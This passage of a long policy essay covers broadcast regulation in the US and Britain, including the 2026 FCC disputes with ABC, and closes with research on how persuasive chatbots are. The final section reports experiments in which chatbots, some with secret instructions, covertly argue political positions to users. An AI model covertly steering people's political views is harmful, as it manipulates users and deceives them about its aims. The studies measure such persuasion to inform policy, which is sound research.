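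The ban on broadcast cigarette advertising probably did little to reduce smoking at first. According to *Cigarette Advertising and Public Policy*, Hamilton and a later study by Bishop and Yoo found no significant effect on total demand. Tremblay and Tremblay argue in *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking* that such studies overlook competition. Companies compete less when they can't advertise, they say, which raises prices and so reduces smoking. Lewit and colleagues, extrapolating from their data on teenagers, thought the ban was about as effective as the anti-smoking messages it replaced. Nobody tried removing the commercials and paying for those messages to continue.

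### How the ban would fare in court today

Six radio companies challenged the ban and lost in *Capital Broadcasting Company v. Mitchell* (1971). Two of the three judges on a federal trial court in Washington held that product advertising had only limited protection under the First Amendment. They added that broadcasters could still say whatever they liked about cigarettes, as long as they didn't sell airtime for cigarette ads. J. Skelly Wright, who had joined Bazelon's 1968 decision, dissented. The FCC had said when it required replies that cigarette commercials took a position on a public controversy, and Wright reasoned that if they did, they deserved real protection. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 1972 without an opinion.

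Four years later the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects commercial advertising. Under the Central Hudson test of 1980, the government could easily show a substantial interest in reducing smoking. It would have more difficulty showing that the ban directly advances that interest, because smoking rose in the years after the ban took effect. It would also have to explain why it needed to restrict speech when it could raise cigarette taxes. Lewit and colleagues estimated that a 10% price rise would reduce the share of teenagers who smoke by about 12%.

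Beales (2004), in *Advertising to Kids and the FTC*, doubts that the ban would survive a court challenge. He cites a 2001 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts rule against outdoor tobacco advertising within 1,000 feet of schools, because the rule also kept truthful information from adults. But the outcome is uncertain, because the Court accepted in that case that advertising encourages under-age smoking, and it has traditionally allowed more regulation of broadcasting than of other media. The companies with the most to gain from a challenge have shown little interest in returning to television.

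### The FTC's case for protecting young children

In 1978 the FTC proposed a much broader restriction on television advertising. Action for Children's Television and two other advocacy groups had asked it to act, and the head of the Food and Drug Administration supported them because of the damage sugar does to teeth. The proposal, which people called "kidvid", had three parts:

1. Stations could not show any commercials to audiences with a significant share of children too young to understand what advertising is for. The FTC's staff first set this age at under eight.
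2. They could not advertise the foods most harmful to teeth to audiences with a significant share of children aged 8 to 11.
3. Companies advertising other sugary foods to the older group would have to pay for nutritional or health messages.

The ban for the youngest children rested on the theory that they don't know commercials are meant to persuade. Adults discount a commercial because they know the advertiser wants their money. A child who doesn't know this may trust a cartoon tiger's advice about cereal as if it came from a kind adult. Westen (2006), who ran the proceeding, recalls in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* that the FTC's staff compared this to subliminal advertising, because they thought both bypassed people's mental defences. The comparison is more convincing than most warnings about subliminal advertising, because the staff had evidence about how children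 understood what they saw.

Children aged 2 to 11 watched about 25 hours of television a week and saw at least 20,000 commercials a year, about 7,000 of them for sugary products. Psychologists told the FTC that some children aged 3 to 5 thought the characters lived inside the set. Slightly older children said they could tell a commercial from a programme, but when asked to explain the difference, they might say that the commercial was funnier.

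The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. Mnookin and Foote (1980) point out that it relied mainly on unfairness, which had few precedents, instead of deception, which was better established and had clearer limits. This gave the staff more freedom but made the agency look as though it could ban whatever it disliked.

### The "national nanny"

On 1 March 1978 *The Washington Post* called the plan "a preposterous intervention" that would turn the FTC into "a great national nanny". It thought the agency was trying to protect children from their parents' weaknesses. Michael Pertschuk, the FTC's chairman, had expected politicians to hesitate to side with sweet manufacturers against families. In *Stoning the National Nanny*, he admits that this was a serious misjudgement (Pertschuk, 1981). After a liberal newspaper ridiculed the proposal, Congress saw that it could attack it at little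 political risk, and the FTC could no longer claim to be defending families.

The cereal, sugar, toy and broadcasting industries raised $16 million to fight the proposal, equal to about a quarter of the FTC's budget. Cigarette companies joined them because they thought they would be next. Westen regrets putting all the remedies into one proceeding, because this united opponents who might otherwise have ignored each other. Advertisers persuaded a trial judge to disqualify Pertschuk for bias after he gave a frank speech on the subject. An appeals court reversed the decision, but he stepped aside anyway.

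In spring 1980 Congress let the FTC's funding lapse, and the agency briefly closed. The FTC Improvements Act of that year barred the agency from treating children's advertising as unfair in this proceeding or any similar one. The FTC could still have tried to write a rule against deception, but few people expected it to. It also told Congress that it would use a narrower test, under which a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. Congress later wrote this test into law. Critics still use the insult "national nanny", which Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) applies to an FTC proposal on AI chatbots.

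### Why the FTC could not write the rule

The FTC ended its proceeding on children's advertising in October 1981 on its staff's recommendation. By then the agency had collected more than 60,000 pages of written comments and 6,000 pages of testimony. The staff concluded that children aged six and under could not understand the persuasive purpose of advertising, but that the FTC had no workable way to protect them.

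A disclosure was useless for children who didn't know what an advertisement was. A ban had to identify the programmes that young children watched, but these were mostly the same ones everybody else watched. A rule covering programmes in which young children made up at least 30% of the audience would have affected only one network programme, the much-admired *Captain Kangaroo*. A 20% threshold would have affected 24, most of them on weekend mornings, when young children did only 13% of their viewing. Up to four fifths of those audiences could have been old enough to understand commercials. The staff also considered covering advertisements "aimed at" young children, but could not decide whether to judge this by the advertiser's intention or the advertisement's effect.

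The rules on sugar had similar problems. Sticky foods can damage teeth more than sweet ones, so a rule based on tooth decay might have banned commercials for raisins and allowed them for fizzy drinks. Dental researchers had no agreed way to measure the risk of a particular food. As for the compulsory health messages, the staff could not show that soft drink commercials changed children's long-term attitudes to nutrition.

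Westen argues that the FTC gave up mainly for political reasons. Beales, who later ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, thinks the agency had overreached and that parents could turn off the television. Westen replies that deceiving a child is wrong whether or not the child has parents, and asks why companies spend billions advertising to children if parents make all the decisions. This answers the principle well, but it doesn't solve the problem of mixed audiences, which would have remained even under a friendlier Congress.

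The FTC did much better with narrower complaints. It acted against commercials in which a ballerina doll appeared to twirl unaided and a toy horse stood up by itself, when the real toys could do neither. An official can prove such a case by buying the toy and trying it. The FTC also challenged a commercial showing a young girl using an electric hairdryer beside a basin full of water. That was an unfairness case, but the danger was visible on the screen, so proving it didn't require a theory of how children think.

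### Counting minutes

Congress returned to the subject with the Children's Television Act of 1990. President Reagan had refused to sign an earlier version in 1988, citing free speech, but President Bush let this one become law without his signature. The act limits commercials in children's programmes to 12 minutes an hour on weekdays and 10.5 at weekends, on both broadcast and cable television. It also requires the FCC to consider whether a station has served children's educational needs when deciding whether to renew its licence.

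Stations keep records of their commercials and report on their compliance, and the FCC can fine those that exceed the limit. In 2004 the owner of Nickelodeon, a children's cable channel, paid $1 million to settle complaints that the channel had exceeded it, and Disney paid $500,000 over another channel. The FCC needs only the schedule, the running time of the commercials and a definition of a children's programme, and doesn't have to judge what a child understood. The definition is the least certain of the three. The cigarette ban was simple to enforce for a similar reason, although Congress had to extend it to little cigars in 1973.

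An unfairness rule would have required the FTC to establish what children of a certain age believed, how the commercial affected them, and whether a restriction would help them without depriving everyone else. Companies could have their own experts dispute each point. With a limit on advertising time, Congress only has to settle the argument once, when it sets the limit.

The FCC has tried to stop advertisers from using the programmes themselves to get around the limit. If a station shows a commercial for a toy during a programme based on that toy, the FCC counts the entire programme as advertising. It doesn't count the programme as advertising without such a commercial, even if the programme increases sales of the toy. In 2022 the FCC proposed fining Sinclair more than $2.6 million because its stations had shown a Hot Wheels commercial during a Hot Wheels cartoon.

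The 1990 limits were also generous. The weekend limit was looser than the broadcasters' own voluntary code in the 1970s, which had allowed 9.5 minutes an hour at weekends and 12 on weekdays. The Act still lets a station show five-year-olds ten minutes of commercials an hour, although the FTC's staff had found that children of that age could not understand them.

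## Balance rules still in force in the United States and Britain

Officials could at first enforce the American equal time rule mostly by counting, as with the limit on children's commercials. Congress wrote the rule into the Radio Act of 1927 and kept it as section 315 of the Communications Act of 1934. It outlasted the fairness doctrine, which the FCC abandoned in 1987, because only Congress can repeal a statute. But exemptions that Congress added in 1959 made the rule depend on whether a programme is genuine news, and the FCC and the ABC network disputed that question in 2026. Britain has required a vaguer kind of balance, called due impartiality, since it legalised commercial television in 1954.

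### How equal time works

A US station that lets a candidate use its airtime must give every rival for the same office an equal opportunity. The FCC counts a person as a candidate only if, among other things, they have publicly announced a run and are legally qualified to hold the office. A "use" is any appearance in which the audience can recognise the candidate's voice or picture, even if politics never comes up. Television stations therefore avoided Ronald Reagan's old films while he was running for president. Appearances by supporters don't count, so a talk show host can praise one candidate every day without the station having to offer the others airtime.

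The rival gets comparable time, in a slot with a similar potential audience, and pays only if the first candidate paid. Stations record free appearances in a public file, and rivals have a week to ask for their own time. Before a primary election, only candidates in the same party's contest count as rivals, so an interview with a Democrat may entitle only other Democrats to a reply.

The procedure can work quickly. Kamala Harris appeared on *Saturday Night Live* just before the 2024 election, and Brendan Carr, then an FCC commissioner and now its chairman, accused NBC of breaking the law. *Unequal Enforcement of the Equal Time Rule* (Terry and Ugland, 2026) points out that NBC offered Donald Trump equal time, so there was no violation.

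The rule was harder to apply to news coverage. In 1959 Lar Daly, a fringe candidate for mayor of Chicago, demanded airtime because news programmes had shown the sitting mayor, and the FCC agreed. That ruling would have made it very hard for stations to cover elections, and within months Congress exempted candidates' appearances in four kinds of "bona fide", or genuine, news: newscasts, news interviews, documentaries in which the candidate is incidental, and live coverage of news events.

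Congress suspended the equal-time rule so that John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon could debate in 1960, but there were no more televised presidential debates until 1976, after the FCC had decided to treat them as news events. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press blames the rule for this 16-year gap. The rule is only part of the explanation, since Lyndon Johnson in 1964 and Nixon in 1972 were far ahead and had little reason to debate.

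The FCC also read the exemption for news interviews narrowly at first. In 1960 it refused to apply it to Jack Paar's *Tonight Show*. From 1984 it became more generous, starting with Phil Donahue's daytime talk show. In 2002 its staff exempted *The View*, an ABC daytime show in which several hosts discuss the news and interview guests. Howard Stern's radio show followed in 2003 and Jay Leno's *Tonight Show* in 2006. The FCC asks three things about a programme:

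- whether it is regularly scheduled;
- whether the broadcaster or an independent producer controls it;
- whether the producers choose guests, content and format for their news value, and not to help or harm a candidate.

Anyone can check the first two from a schedule and a contract. The third is harder to check because officials must judge a producer's motives, and nearly every political talk show host has opinions.

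### The inquiry into *The View*

Carr suggested in September 2025 that *The View* might be breaking the rule. On 21 January 2026 the FCC's Media Bureau, the staff office that oversees broadcasters, warned television stations not to assume that their talk shows were exempt. It said that each earlier ruling covered only the programme reviewed, as it was at the time, and that it had received no evidence that any current late-night or daytime talk show would qualify. The bureau argued that stations have free use of a valuable public resource and should not be "unfairly putting their thumbs on the scale" for a candidate.

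The bureau was right that the Leno ruling didn't automatically cover every comedian who hosts a talk show, but it used history selectively. It stressed that the ruling contradicted the 1960 decision on Paar, yet acknowledged in a footnote that the staff in 2006 had considered the Paar standard out of date.

In February Carr confirmed that the FCC was investigating *The View*. ABC's *Reply Comments* cite a letter of 26 March in which the Media Bureau directed the network to seek a formal ruling on the show. ABC and its Houston station, KTRK, petitioned for the ruling on 7 May. They relied on the 2002 decision and questioned whether the equal time statute was constitutional. On 22 May the FCC asked the public to comment on both points. It emphasised that the rule doesn't stop anyone from interviewing a candidate, and described the 2002 decision as "a letter from an FCC staffer".

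By July more than 77,000 comments had arrived, and ABC said most of them favoured the show. *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'* (Noveck, 2026) quotes the network's argument that the First Amendment does not let the government "sit in an editor's chair". In mid-July the website of conservative talk show host Sean Hannity relayed a report that the FCC was preparing to rule against the programme, under the headline *FCC Poised to Rule ABC's "The View" Is Not a News Program*.

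The FCC inquiry seems to have affected *The View* well before any ruling. *'The View' throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry* (Tani, 2026) reported that the show had cut its bookings of candidates since February. *'The View' Holds Off Interviewing Democrats in Competitive Races* (Cortright, 2026) reported that it had interviewed no Democrats in competitive races in that time. A show about politics would normally want more candidates as the midterm elections approached, so this is good evidence of a chilling effect, although it concerns one programme over five months. Viewers didn't hear from the candidates' rivals either. The easiest way to comply was to avoid the subject, as stations did in the fairness doctrine era when they refused both sides of the bottle-recycling campaign.

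The rule itself creates that incentive. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, points out in its *Comments to FCC Regarding Statutory Equal Opportunities Requirements* that some elections have dozens of qualified candidates, so a station that strictly owes time to all of them will prefer to invite none. ITIF also argues that the statute would fail strict scrutiny, because it applies only when the speaker is a candidate and treats news differently from other programmes. These are strong arguments, but the Supreme Court has never overruled *Red Lion*.

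### Television and talk radio

Critics also object that the FCC enforces the equal time statute selectively. The statute covers radio as well as television, and the best-known political talk shows on American radio are mostly conservative. The January notice addressed only television, though its logic seems to apply equally to radio, as the law firm Wiley observed in *FCC Equal Opportunities Rule May Apply to Talk Shows* (2026). ABC told the FCC that the agency's enforcement was inconsistent and could threaten talk radio next, according to TALKERS's *ABC Responds to FCC About its Targeting "The View"* (2026). Terry and Ugland's essay is about unequal enforcement.

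The FCC said it concentrated on television because the industry had read too much into the Leno ruling. That explains why it wrote about talk shows, but it is a poor reason to leave out radio, because stations could read just as much into the Stern ruling. TechFreedom (2026), a group that generally opposes media regulation, adds that the FCC said in the Stern case that programmes did not need a formal declaration before interviewing candidates. The group takes the January notice as a sign that the FCC will no longer defer to stations' good-faith judgements about what is news.

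The rule doesn't apply to cable channels or the internet. A candidate whom *The View* turns away can go on a podcast the same afternoon, and the host doesn't have to give anyone else a chance to reply.

### The early review of ABC's licences

In the FCC's other dispute with ABC, the agency's Media Bureau issued an order on 28 April 2026 requiring the eight stations that ABC owns to apply for new licences, although their renewals were not due to begin until 2028. TV Tech's *FCC Orders Early Review of ABC-Owned Broadcast Station Licenses* quotes the order, which cited possible violations of broadcasting law, including the FCC's ban on discrimination, but was not based on the equal time rule.

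The FCC's *Defendants' Combined Motion to Dismiss* (2026) says the agency had spent a year investigating whether the diversity policies of Disney, ABC's owner, discriminated unlawfully. It argues that Disney's answers were inadequate and that a long-standing rule lets the FCC call in licences when an investigation requires it. The stations could continue broadcasting throughout, and Carr said he had not made up his mind.

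The order's timing suggested another motive, since President Trump had recently called for ABC to fire Jimmy Kimmel, its late-night host, over a joke. ABC had already suspended Kimmel in September 2025, after Carr objected to his remarks about the killing of Charlie Kirk and said that "we can do this the easy way or the hard way". The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press argued that the order appeared to be punishment for the network's programmes. It also noted that conservative groups had asked the FCC to refuse the renewals because of ABC's alleged bias, which is unrelated to employment.

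Disney and ABC sued on 18 August. At the hearing on 6 October, their lawyer compared the review to a looming guillotine and said it was already influencing editorial decisions (PBS News, *ABC and Trump's FCC battle in federal court over free speech*, 2026). On 25 November Loren AliKhan, a trial judge in Washington, blocked the review while the case continues. She found that ABC was likely to prove illegal retaliation and wrote, "This is not a close case." She also refused to dismiss the suit (Lindsay, *Judge Halts ABC Early License Renewal Order*, 2026). The government had argued that only an appeals court could hear a challenge to an FCC order.

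Kunzelman and Bedayn report in *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC* that the judge refused ABC's additional request to forbid any formal or informal action to influence its editorial choices, because the network had not specified what further threats it expected. She also did not decide whether *The View* is a news interview programme or whether the equal time rule is constitutional.

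Butts (2026), in *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss*, reported on 30 November that Carr said the FCC would appeal. Commander (2026), in *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*, records that Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, called the agency "a paper tiger" whose threats collapse when broadcasters resist. That may be true in court, but ABC needed seven months and a large legal team to stop the review, and a small station might well have given in.

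### What Britain means by "due" impartiality

British broadcasters must be impartial but do not have to give candidates equal airtime. The Television Act 1954, which ended the BBC's television monopoly, required the new commercial channel to report news with due accuracy and impartiality and to preserve due impartiality on political and industrial controversies and current public policy. The Communications Act 2003 keeps these duties for all television and radio stations licensed by Ofcom, the media regulator. Ofcom has also judged the BBC's impartiality since 2017.

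In Ofcom's code, "due" means "adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme". Broadcasters need not give opposing views equal time or include every argument. What is adequate depends on the topic, the kind of programme and channel, and what the audience expects. A presenter may argue for a personal opinion if the programme, or another clearly linked to it, adequately represents other views. On the most important controversies, the code also requires broadcasters to include a suitably wide range of significant views and give each due weight.

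This flexibility avoids some of the absurdities of American practice, such as counting the seconds for and against motorcycle helmets. It also gives officials a great deal to decide. They go about it in these stages:

1. A viewer complains, normally within 20 working days of the broadcast. Complaints about the BBC usually go to the BBC first.
2. Ofcom's staff watch or listen to the programme and decide whether it may have broken the code. Most complaints end here.
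3. If they investigate, they ask the broadcaster to explain itself, and show it a preliminary decision before making a final one.
4. Ofcom publishes its decision with reasons.
5. For serious, deliberate, repeated or reckless breaches, it can order the broadcaster to air a correction or the regulator's findings. It can also impose a fine of up to £250,000 or 5% of the broadcaster's revenue, whichever is higher, and can shorten or revoke most licences.

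A complainant to Ofcom needs much less evidence than one did under the fairness doctrine. Stations must keep recordings, so Ofcom can check a programme for itself, and nobody has to prove what the station broadcast during the rest of the month.

The heaviest penalties have involved foreign state broadcasters. Ofcom fined the Russian channel RT £200,000 in 2019 for seven programmes, mostly about Syria and the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury, and the courts upheld the decision. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Ofcom revoked RT's licence because it no longer considered the licensee fit to hold one.

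### GB News and the politician as presenter

GB News, which started in June 2021, has tested the rules by employing serving politicians as presenters, most of them on the right. The code allows politicians to present current affairs programmes, unless they are candidates in an election that is under way. It doesn't let them act as newsreaders, interviewers or reporters in news programmes without an exceptional reason.

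In March 2024 Ofcom found that five GB News programmes had broken this rule. Two were hosted by Jacob Rees-Mogg, then a Conservative member of parliament. In one, he announced the verdict in a civil case against Donald Trump as it came in. Ofcom considered that a current affairs show could become a news programme while its host was delivering news.

The High Court disagreed on 28 February 2025. Mrs Justice Collins Rice held that Ofcom had confused two parts of its code. One requires due impartiality for "news, in whatever form", so it can apply to a bulletin within a talk show. The other, the ban on politicians, refers to "news programmes", and reading out a headline does not turn a programme into one. She quashed both decisions about Rees-Mogg's show, and Ofcom then dropped its findings on the other three programmes.

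The judge held Ofcom to the wording of its own rules, as the US Supreme Court had held the government to the wording of the foreign agent registration law in the Viereck case. She didn't question whether due impartiality was lawful. In May 2025 Ofcom proposed new wording that would stop politicians from presenting news in any type of programme. This would close the gap, but someone would still have to decide when a conversation about the day's events becomes news.

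In a separate case about balance itself, GB News gave Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, an hour in February 2024 to answer questions from a studio audience, and 547 people complained. Ofcom accepted the format as legitimate but objected that the audience couldn't follow up its questions, that the presenter hardly challenged Sunak, and that he could criticise Labour without anyone putting Labour's side. The channel had not scheduled a linked programme to make up for this. GB News replied that an independent polling company had chosen the audience and that neither the channel nor Sunak had seen the questions in advance.

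Ofcom fined GB News £100,000 that October but agreed not to collect the money while the channel challenged the decision in court. Some critics saw the fine as an attack on free speech, while others thought Ofcom had been far too patient with a channel that had already broken the code several times. In focus groups that Ofcom commissioned, many people felt uneasy about politicians as presenters, but there was no clear agreement on a ban.

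### The ban on political advertising

Britain also bans paid political advertisements on television and radio. The 1954 Act introduced the ban, and the 2003 Act defines "political" broadly, covering advertisements by parties, advertisements by any organisation whose aims are mainly political, and any advertisement meant to change the law or influence opinion on a public controversy. Parties instead receive free slots for their own broadcasts.

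In 2005 Animal Defenders International, a campaign group, wanted to show a commercial in which a girl sat chained in an animal's cage and a chimpanzee then took her place. The body that checked commercials before broadcast refused it because the group's aims were political. The advertisement was inoffensive, and nobody suggested that the group was rich enough to distort public debate. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban in April 2013 by nine votes to eight.

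The majority accepted that the ban was meant to stop wealthy groups from buying control of public debate. It gave weight to how carefully Parliament had considered narrower rules, such as spending limits or an exemption for small charities. Rich donors could evade such rules by funding several small groups, and officials would have to decide case by case who was acceptable. The group could still use newspapers, posters, the internet and broadcast discussion programmes. The majority held that television and radio had a particularly immediate and powerful effect. It reasoned that people choose what they look at online, and that there was no evidence that the internet had overtaken broadcasting in Britain enough to make special measures unnecessary.

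The dissenting judges found it odd to ban a message on television but allow it on the internet, which was becoming at least as influential. Several of them also argued that the ban caused the harm it was meant to prevent, because it stopped small groups from competing on the air at all in order to protect them from losing. They noted that the same court had ruled in favour of a Swiss animal welfare group in a very similar case in 2001.

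The dissenters' point about the internet has become much stronger since 2013. In 2018 the supermarket Iceland tried to televise an animated film about palm oil and orangutans, but could not get it cleared because Greenpeace had made it. Tens of millions of people watched it online, partly because of the publicity. British parties now buy large amounts of online advertising. Election law limits this through spending caps and, since 2023, has required the ads to name whoever is behind them. The ban no longer keeps paid political video away from voters, but it is still easy to enforce because every commercial is checked before it airs, and it probably still keeps British elections cheaper than American ones. American courts would almost certainly strike down a similar law, since the Supreme Court held in 2010 that the government may not limit independent spending on political speech.

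### Why the duty lasted in Britain

Legal form partly explains why due impartiality survived in Britain while the fairness doctrine ended in the United States. Due impartiality is in an act of Parliament, so Ofcom would have to enforce it even if its board disliked it, whereas an FCC that opposed the fairness doctrine could drop it. The American equal time rule is also in a statute and is still in force, which supports this explanation. European human rights law also helps preserve due impartiality, because it doesn't require British lawyers to defend the duty by showing that broadcast frequencies are scarce.

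When commercial television arrived in Britain, viewers already knew the BBC as a dominant, publicly funded broadcaster that was expected to stay neutral, and the new companies were asked to meet a similar standard. They could afford to because each regional company had a near-monopoly on television advertising in its area for decades. American stations were commercial from the start, and giving free airtime for replies cost them money. GB News has a stronger reason to test the limits of the rules than the early British companies did, because it competes for an audience that wants opinion.

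The regulator's independence probably explains more about how officials have used the British duty than about why it survived. Ministers appoint Ofcom's chair but have no say in its decisions on programmes. The American president chooses the FCC's chairman, and in December 2025 Carr told senators that the FCC was not an independent agency. Britain's arrangement also has weak points. In 2021 ministers reopened the competition for Ofcom's chair after a selection panel judged their favourite, the former *Daily Mail* editor Paul Dacre, unsuitable. He eventually withdrew. But Britain has had no parallel to the Kennedy administration's secret campaign against right-wing radio, or to the order that AliKhan blocked.

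There is little evidence that the duty makes news more balanced. Researchers at Cardiff University found that the prime minister appeared in BBC coverage more often than the leader of the opposition in both 2007 and 2012. The ratio was less than two to one in 2007, under Labour, and more than three to one in 2012, under the Conservatives. Governments make more news than oppositions, so this doesn't prove a breach, but it shows how uneven coverage can be under a rule that requires only "due" impartiality.

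The evidence on trust is no clearer. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 35% of people in Britain said they trusted most news most of the time, against 30% in the United States. The British figure had been 51% ten years earlier, under the same impartiality law. About six in ten still trusted BBC News, far more than trusted the popular newspapers, which have no duty of balance. That comparison favours regulated broadcasters, but the BBC's funding, history and habits may explain some or all of the gap.

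## How persuasive chatbots are

Governments banned subliminal advertising before anyone had shown that it worked, and later research found weak effects at best. The evidence on chatbots is much better. By the end of 2026, researchers had run large experiments in which chatbots changed people's political opinions. They had also run one long trial in which people mostly chose what to talk about, and found a far smaller effect.

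### What happens in a nine-minute conversation

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale, exchanged messages with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statement again. The effect is the difference between their average rating afterwards and that of a control group that had no such conversation. Participants could collect their fee after two exchanges, but on average they stayed for seven, which took nine minutes.

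One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by nearly 12 points. The researchers also varied how they built and instructed the models, to see what made them more persuasive.

| What the researchers compared | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message it had written | 3.6 |
| Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, with different post-training | 3.5 |
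| Open-source models with and without a system that picks the most persuasive reply | 2.3 |
| An instruction to supply facts instead of a plain instruction to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| A model trained with ten times as much computing power | 1.6 |
| A model with information about the user instead of none | 0.4 |

Post-training is the training a model gets after it has learned from a very large body of text. The system in the third row is one form of it. A second model, trained on earlier conversations to predict what changes people's minds, scores at least 12 possible replies and sends the best one. This raised the effect of a small open-source model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with an older version of GPT-4o. A campaign therefore doesn't need a leading company's model to persuade people.

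Giving the models people's opinions, and in some cases their age, gender and party, never added more than one point to their persuasive effect. This is surprising, because many people fear that a chatbot will exploit what it knows about each user. Facts mattered more, and a strong model told to supply information made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. David Rand, who co-wrote the study, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the models are "just good clear explainers".

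Many of the factual claims were wrong, however. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A model that has to produce 25 claims in nine minutes may run out of accurate ones, so this finding doesn't show that false claims persuade better than true ones.

Opinions about candidates are harder to move than opinions about policies, at least in the United States. In a 2025 *Nature* study by Hause Lin and colleagues, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris before the 2024 presidential election moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the effect on opposition voters was about 10 points. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate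 claims.

A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the British study still showed between 36% and 42% of the original shift. Chatbots can also influence what people do, as well as how they answer a questionnaire. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, a study of 14,779 British adults, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found sizable effects on whether people signed real petitions in their own names or gave money to a cause.

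It is less clear that chatbots are more persuasive than the messages people already encounter. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, with campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds. Among 5,267 people and across three issues, the chatbot and the videos were almost exactly equal in persuasiveness. Models have improved since then. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) pitted AI against ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions, and the AI won. The contest was in writing, which may not suit people who are used to arguing aloud.

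In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Chen, Kalla and Le found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models were more persuasive than models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

### What a shift of ten points means

If a group's average agreement with a policy rises from 45 to 55, everyone may have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of the group may have moved by 50 and the rest not at all. The average doesn't show how many people went from opposing the policy to supporting it, so a 10-point rise doesn't mean that a tenth of the group changed sides.

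Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, had a chatbot argue openly with Americans about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The average person moved 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or about 12% of the distance from one end to the other. They report this as 0.36 standard deviations, a unit that compares a shift with how widely people's opinions differ. When they counted support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a vote in favour and every other answer as a vote against, the conversation moved 21% of the votes.

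The vote moved more than average opinion, presumably because many people had seldom thought about the policy and were nearly undecided. Most voters in a presidential race clearly prefer one candidate, so the same shift in average opinion would change far fewer votes there.

### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

Almost all of these experiments paid people to discuss politics with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. They measure the effect of such a conversation, but not how often people would have one without being paid. Outside an experiment, someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has no reason to spend nine minutes discussing taxation with it.

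Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot service to find out how much this matters. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. In August 2026 they divided these people at random into three groups:

- One group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks.
- Another used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of basic income, but only where the subject came up naturally.
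- The last group used the ordinary chatbot and then had the single open argument that moved 21% of the hypothetical votes.

Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as much as the one open conversation did. The shift in hypothetical votes was about 1%, and the margin of error included zero.

One reason is that basic income rarely came up. The researchers had picked the subject because it is relevant to jobs, money and AI, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, and the share rose to 60%. Even so, the chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of its conversations.

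Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because even people who received the arguments moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations. The secret arguments were also short, and could be a passing remark in an answer about household budgets rather than a sustained debate. The sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words in a typical secret attempt, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Velez and colleagues tested whether the secret instructions had just been badly written. They used similar instructions to promote a positive view of social media and paid people to talk about that subject. Opinion moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later, so the method worked when people were already discussing the topic.

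Even in the secret version, users were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that tried this would risk losing customers. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The differences were about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, participants knew they were in a study, and those who received the secret arguments used the service about as much as everyone else.

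A determined company could also go further than the experiment by training a model to persuade instead of just instructing it to, or by making it lean in one political direction on every subject. Velez and colleagues reply that outsiders could detect a broader effort more easily. They also expect weaker effects on issues where people have firmer opinions.

The experiment is good evidence against the fear that chatbots can quietly change a country's political views while people use them for unrelated tasks, such as planning a holiday. It is weaker evidence about people who ask a chatbot about an election, since they bring up the subject themselves and want a full answer.

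### Telling people that AI wrote the message

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment on an obvious remedy, telling people that a message was written by AI. In it, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing. More than nine in ten of those given a label believed it. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average, and the label made no significant difference, regardless of how much people knew about the policy or how much experience they had with AI.

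Research on sponsored content similarly found that labels help people recognise advertising but hardly make them resist it. An AI label may do even less, because it discloses that AI was used but not who used it. A reader who learns that a tobacco company paid for an article has a reason to doubt it, but learning that software wrote the article gives no hint of which way it might be slanted.

Telling people about a chatbot's slant may work better. DiGiuseppe and Robison, whom Velez and colleagues cite, found in a 2026 experiment that chatbots persuade less when people perceive them as politically biased. Orchinik and Rand found the same year that a brief lesson about AI gave people some protection.

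But people can still be persuaded by a chatbot they are suspicious of, so a disclosure rule can make persuasion honest without making it much weaker. In the open argument about basic income, participants knew they were talking to a chatbot. They rated it as far more biased, and far more intent on persuading them, than other people rated a chatbot that talked about autumn, but they still changed their minds.

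### Chatbots in the 2026 midterms

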